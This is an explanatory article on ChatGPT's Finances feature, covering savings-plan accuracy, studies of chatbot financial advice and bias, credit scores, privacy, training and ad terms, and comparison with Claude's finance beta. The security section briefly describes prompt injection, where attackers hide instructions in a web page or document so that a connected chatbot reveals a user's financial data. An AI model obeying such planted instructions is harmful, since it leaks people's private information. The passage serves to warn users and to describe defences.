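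Compared with average spending, the plan would save roughly $235 to $345 a month, less than half of what ChatGPT estimated. The dining estimate is the furthest off, since keeping to the $450 limit would save about $53 a month and ChatGPT estimated $150 to $250. The saving on transportation could be even lower than the table shows, because ChatGPT's limit excludes required repairs but its description of the spending includes car maintenance.

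ChatGPT may have compared its limits with a recent, more expensive month. To save $200 on dining with a $450 limit, the user would have to be spending $650 a month. They could have spent that much in April, but then their dining would have averaged about $434 a month over the rest of the period. That is already under the limit, so the plan would have worked in April but made no difference in a typical month. The answer has no month-by-month figures, so the user can't tell which comparison ChatGPT made.

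With the automatic $500 transfer that ChatGPT recommended, a user who kept to every limit would still be $155 to $265 short each month compared with their usual spending, or about $465 to $795 over the three-month plan. Someone earning $110,000 can perhaps absorb that, but a user with a small checking balance could overdraw their account or end up with a larger card bill.

The mistake is easy to miss because the savings in ChatGPT's table do add up to $705. The Decoder repeated the total and described it as based on real transaction data. The transactions may well be right, but the savings estimates don't follow from them. Users can guard against this mistake by asking ChatGPT for the monthly average in each category before they accept a limit.

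### Errors in the spending totals

The check above assumes that ChatGPT's category totals are correct, which they may not be. Besides card payments that count the same purchase twice, OpenAI warns of three other sources of error in a spending breakdown:

- **Transfers.** A user moves $500 from checking to savings. If ChatGPT treats the transfer as an expense, their spending looks $500 higher than it was. This is especially awkward for someone following a savings plan, because saving more would make them appear to spend more.
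- **Reimbursements.** A user pays $240 for a group dinner and three friends each send back $60. The dinner cost the user $60, but the dining total will show $240 unless ChatGPT matches the incoming payments to the bill.
- **Pending transactions.** A restaurant first puts through a pending charge of $60, then a final one of $72 that includes the tip. If both stay in the data, a $72 meal becomes $132.

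Categories are also uncertain because a transaction usually shows where someone shopped but not what they bought. A $90 payment to Target could be for food, clothes or both. In OpenAI's savings example, ChatGPT lists Target and "household extras" under shopping, although groceries and household goods have their own category. Mistakes like this don't change the total, but they make a spending limit on any one category less reliable.

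Missing data is harder to notice than double counting. If a bank supplies only a limited history, a total for "this year" could leave out January and February without looking wrong. Asking ChatGPT which transactions it included is a good way to check a suspiciously large total, but people have less reason to question one that is too low.

Paying for Pro would probably not help much with these problems. A stronger model might recognize transfers better, but it can't recover transactions that the bank never sent.

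### Hands-on tests

Schwartz's July 1 test, published in TechRadar as *I tried ChatGPT's new finance feature*, is the most detailed description of someone using Finances with their own accounts. Schwartz connected "some" accounts, but doesn't say how many, and asked three questions.

The first question was how much Schwartz had spent on eating out that year. ChatGPT broke down the spending by restaurant, including deliveries, and showed that it had risen recently, which Schwartz put down to better weather for walking into town. Spending also peaked a few times around birthdays and family celebrations.

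The second question was about subscriptions. ChatGPT listed charges for streaming, software and other services together and suggested checking whether each was still worth paying for. Schwartz found this one of the most practical parts of the test.

Schwartz then asked what had changed in that month's spending. ChatGPT responded with questions about a few large purchases at unfamiliar places. When Schwartz explained that they were gifts, ChatGPT treated them as one-offs and concluded that everyday spending had stayed fairly steady.

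TechRadar reports no errors, which is encouraging, but it doesn't mention checking any total against a bank statement. Schwartz recognized the patterns, but they can look right even when the amounts are wrong. All three questions were about past spending. Schwartz did not ask for a savings plan or advice on whether to pay off debt or invest, where a mistake could cost more.

*We Gave AI Chatbots 5 Financial Challenges. Here's How They Did* (Taylor, 2026), published by the personal finance publisher Kiplinger, compared chatbots with certified financial planners. According to a summary by CFP Board, which certifies planners in the United States, the chatbots' guidance was often sound but frequently fell short on people's personal circumstances and emotions. The board's chief executive, K. Dane Snowden, argued that a human who is accountable for the advice should ultimately be involved. His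 view is reasonable, though the board has an interest in people using planners.

### Can a chatbot read four months of bank statements?

*CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest independent test to what Finances does. It tested ten models on 405 tasks based on messy everyday records, such as group chats, workout logs and transaction histories. Each task had a checklist averaging 13 items, and a model solved the task only if its answer met every item. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of the tasks.

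One task involved a woman who was planning to move and had lost income because of an injury. She supplied four months of bank statements and asked which recurring expense was hurting her savings most. She also wanted monthly totals, three to five transactions as evidence, and a comparison with her savings goal for March.

GPT-5.4 correctly identified convenience store spending as the problem, ignoring distractions such as gambling and subscription charges, and found the savings goal. But it got every monthly total wrong, partly because it counted withdrawals from ATMs inside the stores as purchases. The researchers' checklist allowed for counting withdrawals this way, but the totals were still wrong. GPT-5.4 also speculated about the user's habits, although she had asked it to stick to the documents.

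The result fits the savings plan in OpenAI's announcement, where ChatGPT chose sensible categories to cut but got the amounts wrong. Finances might do better than GPT-5.4 did here because it uses a newer model and Plaid supplies transactions as structured data, which software can add up exactly. But OpenAI does not explain how Finances calculates its totals, and exact addition would not stop it from counting a cash withdrawal as shopping.

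The strict marking makes GPT-5.4 look worse than it would seem to many users. When Dou and colleagues counted a task as solved if the answer met at least 60% of the checklist, the model's score rose from 19% to about 77%. Headlines about chatbots and money are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the marking rules. In September 2026, for instance, Tom's Guide reported in *AI could be costing you money* that a new study had found chatbots get most financial questions wrong. Strict marking makes sense for a bank balance, though, because a mostly correct answer can still give the wrong total.

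The study also gives some idea of how much Pro subscribers gained from the "Extra High" reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 solved about 15% of the tasks on low, 19% on high and 22% on extra high, so the last step added around three percentage points. This was an older model and most of the tasks weren't about money, but the gain is about as modest as the one on OpenAI's benchmark.

### Advice over a lifetime

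Many users want advice on what to do with their money as well as an accurate reading of their statements. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of advice by asking 1,000 US adults to write prompts about their finances. Each person described their situation and asked how much to spend, how much to save and how to invest.

The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year of their adult lives, with realistic changes in pay, employment and markets. For each simulated person, they took a prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status and replaced the figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered, and a second model converted the answer into amounts to save, spend and invest.

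Following the advice would have brought most respondents closer to what economists recommend. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, whereas many real respondents had little saved at any age. GPT-5.2 also steered people toward diversified stock funds instead of individual stocks or crypto, and its advice lowered the percentage of their money in stocks after age 45.

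GPT-5.2 was weaker on the details. It told people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It relied on round numbers and fixed rules for withdrawals in retirement. It also rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of what has grown and buying other assets to restore the original mix.

A more detailed prompt written by the researchers improved the advice on job loss and reduced the reliance on simple rules, but did not lead to more rebalancing. This is mildly encouraging for Finances, which can collect many of the same details from a user's accounts. But the prompt also mentioned lifetime planning and told the model to act in the user's best interest, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

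The study is a limited guide to Finances. Nobody actually followed the advice, and the simulation left out housing, insurance and managing credit. GPT-5.2 also had no memory of its earlier answers, while Finances can save a user's goals. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, so the findings are probably not specific to GPT-5.2.

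### Different advice for different people

Choukhmane and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 recommended putting less into stocks when it answered prompts written by women. To find out why, they took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the label, which changed GPT-5.2's advice even when the prompts were otherwise identical.

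Simulated people also had about 5% more wealth at age 60 when the prompts came from men, people who scored well on financial literacy or people who had already used AI for financial guidance. Connecting accounts could narrow these gaps a little because users would no longer have to mention the relevant balances, but it would not stop the model from reacting to a user's gender.

A smaller University of Georgia study, described in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026), also found differences by race. The researchers gave seven chatbots three fictional cases and changed only the person's race and gender. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans. All seven suggested the same 4% withdrawal rate for a retiree, which is standard advice, and the researchers considered the guidance sound overall.

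By contrast, Choukhmane and colleagues found that adding a racial label made almost no difference to GPT-5.2's recommendations. Their result is probably the better guide for that model, because they used hundreds of real prompts instead of three invented cases. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time, so in a small test, random variation may look like bias. But the University of Georgia team asked directly about emergency funds, so the two results don't completely contradict each other.

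### Would users notice a bad answer?

ChatGPT does not always catch a mistake in the user's question. In September 2025 the British consumer organization Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions on money, law, health and other subjects, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real allowance was £20,000. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

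ChatGPT scored 64% across all 40 questions, behind Perplexity at 71%, according to TechRound. The models have changed a lot since then, so the score is a poor guide to GPT-5.5. The ISA question is still useful for testing newer models. An American could make the same sort of mistake about the annual contribution limit for a retirement account, and connecting a bank account would not necessarily reveal it.

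People are not very good at judging the advice they get, either. In the user study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with a chatbot that tailored its advice to them, but could not tell it apart from one that did not. They also trusted an extroverted chatbot more than a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave worse advice.

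User satisfaction is weak evidence that Finances gives good answers. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio who asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to pay off debt or to save more in a Roth IRA, a type of retirement account. He took ChatGPT's suggestion to save in the Roth IRA, and said being able to ask at any time eased his anxiety about money.

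Whether the advice was good depends heavily on the debt's interest rate. Paying off a card that charges 24% is usually better than investing, but paying off a 4% loan can often wait. Finances could look up the rate in some cases, but OpenAI says not every institution shares it. A user with a question like Kendrick's should check that ChatGPT has the right rate before following its answer.

### Criticism of ChatGPT's credit answers

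On November 23, 2026, two months after OpenAI added credit scores to Finances, Ali Ault told Mortgage Professional America that "ChatGPT is wrong about credit all the time" (Sexton, 2026). Ault, who has arranged home loans for 23 years, argued that most people can't spot the errors because they don't already know the right answer.

Ault gave no error rate or example of a wrong answer about credit, and it is unclear from the article whether she had used Finances. She founded LevelUp Score, which makes credit software, so she benefits if people distrust ChatGPT about credit. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

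One of Ault's points does apply to Finances. She said that many consumer tools show a credit score, VantageScore 3.0, that mortgage lenders don't use. A borrower might see 700 in an app and then learn that the lender's figure is 640. Finances shows VantageScore 3.0 too. OpenAI discloses this in its help article and warns that some lenders use other scores, sometimes with substantially different results. But in the same article it suggests asking ChatGPT what to understand about your credit before applying for a mortgage, and a good answer would have to start with the difference between the scores.

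ChatGPT can also have two different balances for the same card, because bank connections and Experian reports update at different times. If a user pays off a $2,000 balance, the bank connection may show the payment within days, while the Experian report still lists the debt until the lender reports the change and the report updates. A user who asks how much they owe needs to check which balance ChatGPT used.

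## What subscribers share, compared with ChatGPT Health and Claude's finance beta

When a Plus subscriber disconnects a bank from Finances, OpenAI deletes the synced account data within 30 days. Financial memories and past conversations about that data stay in ChatGPT until the user deletes them. OpenAI may also train its models on those conversations unless the user turns off a setting that is on by default.

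### From connection to deletion

If a Plus subscriber connects a checking account and a credit card in early July 2026, Plaid sends ChatGPT the balances, transactions and debts for those two accounts.

Connecting an account doesn't give ChatGPT a subscriber's full account number, which an uploaded bank statement often shows. But a statement usually covers a month, and the connection keeps syncing until the subscriber ends it. OpenAI doesn't say in its help article how many months or years of transactions it collects.

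In mid-July she asks ChatGPT why June was so expensive. The answer mentions $140 at a pharmacy and $300 to a therapist. Those details are now in her chat history as well as in the synced data. The sample savings plan in OpenAI's launch announcement includes the user's salary and 14 weeks of spending in five categories, all in a single reply.

She also mentions that she owes her parents $3,000, and ChatGPT saves this as a financial memory. OpenAI says these memories inform financial conversations "across ChatGPT", so the debt could come up in a chat she starts outside the Finances page.

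In September she disconnects Finances in ChatGPT's settings. Her accounts disappear from the Finances page immediately, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI has 30 days to delete the synced data. Plaid also deletes the data from the ChatGPT connection within 30 days, though it may keep some information where the law allows or requires it. If she has used Plaid to link the same bank to another budgeting app, that link keeps working, and she can review it in Plaid Portal, Plaid's website for managing connections.

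The July conversation still lists the pharmacy and the therapist, and ChatGPT still stores the memory about her parents. To remove them, she has to delete the conversation from her history and the memory from the Finances page or the settings menu. Carter (2026) reports in *Is ChatGPT Safe?* that OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions. If she deletes both on the same day, most of the information should be gone a month later. If she only disconnects her bank, the conversation could stay in her account for years.

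Cancelling Plus may not delete a user's financial data. OpenAI's help article says the data is deleted after a user disconnects Finances or removes an account, but it doesn't mention cancelled subscriptions. Anyone who cancels Plus and no longer wants to use Finances should disconnect it themselves, and anyone who has linked a credit report also needs to disconnect Experian separately.

### Model training is on by default

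In Finances, conversations that use connected accounts follow the same training setting as the user's other chats. On personal plans, including Plus and Pro, OpenAI can use those chats to train its models unless the user opts out. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026).

Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" under "Data controls" in Settings, or by submitting a "Do not train on my content" request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says either method is enough. Opting out is best done before connecting a bank, because it does not affect data that OpenAI has already used.

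In September, some users on the forum Hacker News reported that the setting had switched back on after an app update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. There is no way to tell from a forum thread how common the problem is, and some of those users may have misremembered their settings. Many people had reason to change plans once Plus included Finances, either upgrading to get it or downgrading from Pro without losing it, and those who did may want to check the setting again.

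People at OpenAI can still read some conversations after a user opts out of training. Carter notes that the company stores chats and can review ones that its systems flag.

The training rule covers only conversations. Finances also syncs every available transaction in a connected account, including many that the user never asks about. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement or help article whether it may train on those transactions. It may well not, but it has made an explicit promise about synced health records and has not made the same promise here. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts* said the company was keeping "mum on data use", which was too strong for conversations but fair for the synced data.

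### Temporary chats

ChatGPT's temporary chats do not appear in a user's history and cannot access connected financial accounts. They suit general questions, such as how bankruptcy works, that a user wants to keep separate from their bank records.

In August 2026, OpenAI added an option to personalize temporary chats. The option did not give those chats access to bank data, according to the Finances help article, which OpenAI has updated since October.

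It is less clear whether temporary chats use financial memories. The same article says they don't use memories for personalization, but that is hard to reconcile with an option to personalize them. OpenAI may not have revised that sentence after August. Until it clarifies the rule, leaving personalization off is the safer choice for a user who wants to keep a saved debt or savings goal out of a temporary chat.

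### How the terms for ChatGPT Health changed

OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT on July 23, four weeks after Finances reached Plus. Health lets US users connect medical records and data from Apple Health, and it opened to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans at the same time. Finances took from May to October to reach the same four plans.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT Health with a small group first, but the users it invited in January came from all four plans, not just Pro, so the company could learn from free users before the wider launch.

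In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models (the general models behind ChatGPT) on connected records or conversations that used them, and not to use either to target ads. The promise applied regardless of the user's general training settings, which made it much stronger than the terms for Finances.

Health also asks for permission by default before ChatGPT uses connected records in a reply, and the user can allow it once or always. OpenAI's help article for Finances doesn't describe a similar prompt. It says ChatGPT can use connected financial data in an ordinary chat when a question relates to it, so bank details could enter a conversation unexpectedly. For example, someone who asks whether they can afford a trip to Denver might only want typical prices but get an answer that includes their checking balance.

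OpenAI has since weakened the July promise. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on November 19, still rules out using the synced records to train models or target ads. But it says that conversations referring to those records, and content derived from the data, "may be used to improve our models depending on your ChatGPT settings". For example, OpenAI may train on a reply that quotes a user's cholesterol result, though not on the lab report itself.

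This was the second time the protection had become narrower. In January, Health was a separate space within ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not train on any conversation there. OpenAI then found that people with access were having more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. In July, it let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat and limited its no-training promise to conversations that drew on those records. By November 19, the promise covered only the records themselves.

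OpenAI says it made conversations available for training to help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Conversations are useful for this because they show where answers confuse people or leave something out. But a person who connected their records in July because of the original promise must now change a setting to keep the same protection. The notice does not say whether the new rule applies to earlier conversations. It says OpenAI "may" send an email or notification about material changes, so users can't count on getting one.

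The terms for health conversations are now close to those for Finances, though Health still has the permission prompt and the explicit promise about synced data. The change suggests that the terms Finances users accepted when they connected a bank could change too.

### Claude's finance beta

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, launched a competing feature on November 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) describes a beta for US subscribers to its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026) adds that the beta excludes Free, Team and Enterprise users. Like Finances, the feature connects through Plaid and has read-only access.

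Claude receives less data than ChatGPT. For each connected account, it can see the bank's name, the account's name and type, its last four digits, the balance, any credit limit and up to two years of transactions. *Anthropic's Claude Can Now Read Your Bank Accounts* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Claude cannot see investment holdings or mortgage interest rates. This is better for privacy, but Claude therefore can't review a portfolio or use the account data to work out whether refinancing a mortgage would save money.

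Anthropic does not train its models on conversations in Claude's Personal Finance hub, and users don't have to change a setting to opt out. Their usual privacy settings apply to anything they share elsewhere in Claude, so someone who copies a spending breakdown from the hub into an ordinary chat, perhaps to draft an email to their partner, could make it available for training.

Anthropic is less specific than OpenAI about deletion. It says Claude can no longer see an account's data after the user unlinks the account, but its announcement gives no deadline for deleting transactions already received and refers users to the help center for details of how it keeps the data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company deletes conversations from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes them.

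Anthropic can keep chats outside the hub for longer if the user has allowed training. It may then keep de-identified data for up to five years, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services.

| | Finances in ChatGPT | Health in ChatGPT | Personal Finance in Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 15, 2026 (preview) | July 23, 2026 | November 5, 2026 (beta) |
| Plans at launch | Pro | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Pro, Max and Ultra |
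| Region | United States | United States | United States |
| Connected data | Balances, transactions, investments and debts | Medical records and Apple Health | Balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions |
| Training on synced data | No separate rule given | No | No separate rule given |
| Training on conversations that use the data | Depends on the user's setting | No in July; depends on the user's setting by November 19 | No in the finance hub; depends on the user's settings elsewhere |
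| Synced data after disconnecting | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days | Claude loses access; the announcement gives no deletion deadline |
| Past conversations | Stay until the user deletes them | Stay until the user deletes them | User can delete them at any time |

Claude's training terms are better for someone who rarely changes settings. OpenAI commits more clearly to deleting bank data after a user disconnects. Both comparisons rely on the companies' own descriptions, and users have no practical way to check that either company has deleted a transaction.

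### Risks that any budgeting app has

Many of the risks of Finances also apply to an ordinary budgeting app. Both keep a copy of a user's transactions outside the bank, which gives criminals another place to try to steal them. Users of both also rely on a company to protect the data and honor its own terms.

OpenAI's help article says Plaid's security program is designed to meet or exceed industry standards, and lists its certifications, including ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 27701 for privacy. The certifications mean outside auditors have examined Plaid's procedures, which is a good sign, but they can't rule out a breach and don't cover the copy of the data that OpenAI stores.

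Bank of America recently warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants, according to *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (Keverenge, 2026). The warning is sensible, and customers can follow it and still use Finances or Claude's beta. Both use Plaid for the sign-in, so neither requires typing a password into a conversation.

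Someone who gets into a ChatGPT account could read the user's financial data without the bank password. OpenAI recommends turning on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second step at sign-in, such as entering a code. Budgeting apps need the same precaution, but people may be more careless with a ChatGPT account. A family might share one for homework and recipes and forget that it now includes a parent's bank transactions.

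### Risks specific to a chatbot

A budgeting app mostly keeps transactions in its own tables and charts. ChatGPT also copies them into conversations, so disconnecting a bank doesn't remove all the data. A user who shares one of those conversations also shares the figures in it.

People also tell ChatGPT things they would not enter in a budgeting app. A payment to a clinic reveals more when the same account also contains a conversation about symptoms. Florida raised a broader version of this concern when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. According to PPC Land, the state objected to the collection of users' health, financial, relationship and location data. The lawsuit concerns ChatGPT generally, and only Pro subscribers could connect a bank when it was filed.

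Connecting a chatbot to several services creates a further security risk. The campaign group Privacy International warns in *Claude*, its guide to that chatbot's settings, that attackers can exploit such connections to access personal data. For instance, they might hide instructions in a web page or document to try to make the chatbot reveal something private. Read-only access would not stop an attacker from learning about a user's debts or spending this way. The group recommends reviewing connections regularly and removing any no longer needed.

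OpenAI has described how it protects against this kind of leak in Health, though not in reply to Privacy International. When an action by ChatGPT in another connected service could disclose health information, OpenAI first checks that the sharing matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask them to confirm. OpenAI also has teams try to defeat these safeguards. It may protect Finances in the same way, but it doesn't say so in its announcement or help article. A cautious user could disconnect services such as email or file storage while using Finances, or at least the ones they rarely use.

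When OpenAI announced the preview, Paolo Bietolini, an analytics engineer who specializes in website tracking technology, warned that if financial data became part of targeted advertising, "the level of profiling achieved would be hard to ignore." Bank transactions show what people buy, which advertisers often have to guess from the pages people visit.

PPC Land reported that OpenAI's announcement did not directly address this concern, and that OpenAI had not announced any plan to use bank data for ads. Bietolini was describing a possibility, not something the company had done. Plus and Pro had no ads, so the concern had little immediate effect on the people who gained access in May and June. It became more pressing in October, when OpenAI opened Finances to the plans that show ads.

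## The opening to free users in October 2026

On October 2, 2026, OpenAI began rolling out Finances on the web, iOS and Android to US users on the Free and Go plans. People in the United States no longer had to pay to connect a bank account to ChatGPT.

According to the dates in OpenAI's release notes, only Pro subscribers had Finances for the first 42 days, from May 15 to June 26. The feature reached the free plan 98 days later, 20 weeks after the Pro launch.

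OpenAI has not explained why the second step took more than twice as long as the first. Cost is one likely reason, since subscribers help pay for the models and the bank connections, while free users bring in money only through ads. Free users also far outnumber subscribers, so any fault would affect more people.

OpenAI gave no reason in its October entry for dropping the charge, but it had said in May that it wanted everyone to have Finances eventually. Ethan Bloch, who joined OpenAI when it bought Hiro, had dealt with pricing before at Digit, an app that automatically moved small amounts into savings. Digit was free until 2017, when it began charging $2.99 a month. Any fee is awkward for a product like that because the people who most need help saving can least afford it, and the $20 price of Plus was a much bigger obstacle than Digit's fee.

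### Credit scores for Plus and Pro

On September 21, eleven days before the free release, OpenAI added credit reports and scores to Finances for Plus and Pro subscribers in the US. The data comes from Experian, one of the three large US credit bureaus.

Users can connect either Experian or Plaid without the other, so someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to see their purchases can still use it to track their credit score.

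To connect, the user fills out an Experian form that verifies their identity and authorizes the sharing. OpenAI tells users to enter personal details and verification codes in that form, not in the chat. Experian then sends ChatGPT the score and the report, which covers reported accounts, balances, credit limits, payment history and inquiries. The check is a soft inquiry, so it doesn't affect the score.

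ChatGPT can then explain what is lowering the score. One common factor is credit utilization, the share of a credit limit that a person is using. Someone who owes $1,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit has a utilization of 30%. If a person has several cards, ChatGPT can point out which one contributes most.

The score and report update once a month, so they are a poor way to check whether a recent payment has helped. Suppose a user pays off a card on October 5, the lender reports the new balance on October 28, and the user's report updates on the 21st of each month. The payment would first affect the score in ChatGPT on November 21, almost seven weeks after the user made it.

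Experian can also send alerts about important changes, such as a new account, inquiry or address, which can be early signs of identity theft. ChatGPT can't freeze the user's credit or dispute an error, so the user has to contact Experian to do either.

The score is a VantageScore 3.0, which runs from 300 to 850. The three bureaus developed this model together, but the number in ChatGPT is based only on Experian's file. Some lenders report to just one or two bureaus, so a loan could be missing from that file and still count in a score based on another bureau's data.

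OpenAI did not announce a separate date for bringing credit scores to the Free and Go plans. Its help article now lists all four plans and doesn't limit the Experian connection to subscribers, so free users can probably use it too.

### What free users get

| | Free | Go | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $8 | $20 | From $100 |
| Standard chat model, early October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol |
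| Standard chat model, late November | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 |
| Ads | Yes, with an opt-out that lowers usage limits | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT Wallet | No | No | From December 2 | From November 13 |

Plus and Pro subscribers shared a default model in Finances in June, but free users joined with a weaker one. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ordinary chats on October 7, giving paying subscribers GPT-6 Sol. A day later, it started giving Free and Go users the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

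The gap widened on November 23, when OpenAI began moving only the paid plans to GPT-6.2. According to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's entries, GPT-6.2 followed instructions on especially challenging prompts 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6. That could matter for budgeting, where a user might ask ChatGPT to leave out rent, count a partner's transfers as income and ignore one expensive trip.

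It is unclear how much worse Luna is at personal finance, because OpenAI has not published a score for it on its finance benchmark. The scores from May are for GPT-5.5. The release notes describe ChatGPT's chats in general and don't mention Finances, but users can ask about their accounts in an ordinary chat, so the same models probably answer those questions.

Luna may be good enough for simple questions, such as when a card payment is due. For harder questions, Free and Go users can select "Think" on the web to have the model reason before it answers. Savings plans need more care, since even the stronger model in OpenAI's launch example got the savings wrong.

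Free users also have lower message limits, so they could use up their messages on other topics before asking about their budget. The dashboard should still be useful then, because it shows spending and upcoming bills without the user having to ask.

### Can bank data influence ads?

OpenAI has not published a rule that specifically allows or forbids using connected financial data to choose ads. But its general ad rules let it use conversations, which can contain figures from a user's bank.

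OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company can always use what a user is discussing in the current chat to choose ads. If the user has ad personalization turned on, it can also use past chats, memory, and "your current chat thread, including personalized model responses".

Suppose a free user asks Finances how to pay off a credit card, and ChatGPT replies that they owe $4,200 at 26% interest. That reply is a personalized response, so the rule, read literally, lets OpenAI use it to pick an ad, even if the user never typed the balance or the interest rate.

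It is less clear whether OpenAI uses financial memories for ads. Its ad rules refer to "memory" without making an exception for them. However, OpenAI describes them as a dedicated type of memory for informing financial conversations, which might suggest that it doesn't use them for ads.

OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* rules out using synced medical data to target ads, but the company did not make the same promise about bank transactions when it opened Finances to the plans with ads. Free users therefore have good reason to check their settings before connecting an account.

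According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, the US privacy policy that OpenAI introduced in the spring allows it to use Free and Go users' personal data to personalize ads, subject to their settings. That permission is broad enough to include bank data, but it doesn't show that OpenAI uses bank data this way.

Advertisers do not receive the data in any case. OpenAI says advertisers get only aggregated results, such as the number of views and clicks, and cannot see a user's chats or memories. It also says ads run on systems separate from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

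### Which ads could appear next to a money question

OpenAI started testing ads in February and at first kept them away from financial advice. It dropped that blanket restriction in April, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Financial companies soon began advertising, and Marketing Brew's *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot* found ads from the broker Robinhood and the comparison site BestMoney.

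OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, allow approved US advertisers to promote credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, brokerages and credit monitoring, among other services. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement, debt assistance and credit repair. The ban is sensible, because companies in those businesses often look for desperate customers.

OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship". It considers the whole conversation, and a passing mention of hardship may not block an ad. A user who can't pay the rent should therefore not see one. Someone with a steady income who wants to clear a $4,200 card balance might well see an ad for a loan, which could be a good deal or leave them deeper in debt.

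The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* warned in May that combining ads with intimate financial data would draw scrutiny from regulators and privacy advocates. It also reported that OpenAI had begun charging advertisers per click instead of per view. Pay-per-click pricing gives OpenAI more reason to show ads people will click, and a person's debts and spending help predict which ads those are.

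PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reported on August 31 that ChatGPT's ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. This probably made it easier for OpenAI to offer Finances for free, though the company has not linked the two.

Free and Go users can use "Ads controls" in Settings to limit how OpenAI uses their data for ads. Turning off personalization stops OpenAI from using other chats for ads, but ads can still reflect the topic of the current chat. Turning off only "Past chats and memory" leaves other personalization on. Temporary chats don't show ads, but they can't access connected accounts.

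People on the Free plan can also remove ads by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, see ads and don't have this option.

Plus subscribers who kept their plan only for Finances can now cancel and still use the feature, but they will move to a plan with ads. OpenAI doesn't say whether their accounts stay connected when they switch. They should set their ad preferences as soon as they switch.

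### What this means for budgeting apps

The free release increased competition for apps that charge for similar features. Monarch, one of the best known, combines a household's accounts, budgets and investments in one place.

Monarch (2026) announced on October 1, the day before Finances opened to free users, that it had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. It also said it had bought the company MBI. That revenue would correspond to about a million subscriptions at the roughly $100 a year Monarch has traditionally charged.

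Monarch reached that figure while ChatGPT's paid subscribers could already use Finances, so the first two releases did not stop people from paying for a budgeting app. But the announcement came too early to show what happened once Finances was free.

Other budgeting companies argue that a general chatbot can't match a specialized product. In May, Origin, which sells a competing app, wrote in *ChatGPT Just Launched Personal Finance Features, But…They're Already Late* that OpenAI was about three years behind dedicated platforms. It said its AI adviser had scored 98.3% on a sample exam for certified financial planners, and compared this with ChatGPT's 82.5 on OpenAI's benchmark.

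Those numbers come from different tests, so readers can't use them to judge which product gives better advice. Also, only Pro subscribers could use the model that scored 82.5.

Specialized apps have some advantages. Monarch calls itself "collaborative" and may suit couples who manage money together, while OpenAI's help article doesn't mention a way to share a Finances dashboard. A paid app also doesn't need to show its customers ads for loans. And some people prefer a fixed budget they can check at a glance to a conversation that may go differently each time.

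The case for ChatGPT is mostly convenience. Many people already ask it about money and won't want to pay for a second app. According to The Next Web, Dylan Lerner, an analyst at Javelin Research, told reporters that OpenAI was trying to own "share of mind" in consumer finance. In other words, people would think of ChatGPT first when they had a question about money.

Finances has also added features that budgeting apps offer. By November it had savings goals, weekly updates and stock watchlists, according to *Mac版ChatGPT新增“财务”入口* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

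Apps like Monarch will probably keep customers who budget closely or share their finances with a partner. They are more likely to lose people who only want to find forgotten subscriptions or review last month's spending, because ChatGPT now does both for free. Several companies are competing for these casual users, including the AI search company Perplexity, which added bank connections through Plaid on May 14, a day before OpenAI's preview.

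It is hard to tell how many customers the apps have lost so far. OpenAI has not published how many people have connected an account, and the 200 million people a month it reported in May include everyone who asks ChatGPT about money, not just Finances users.

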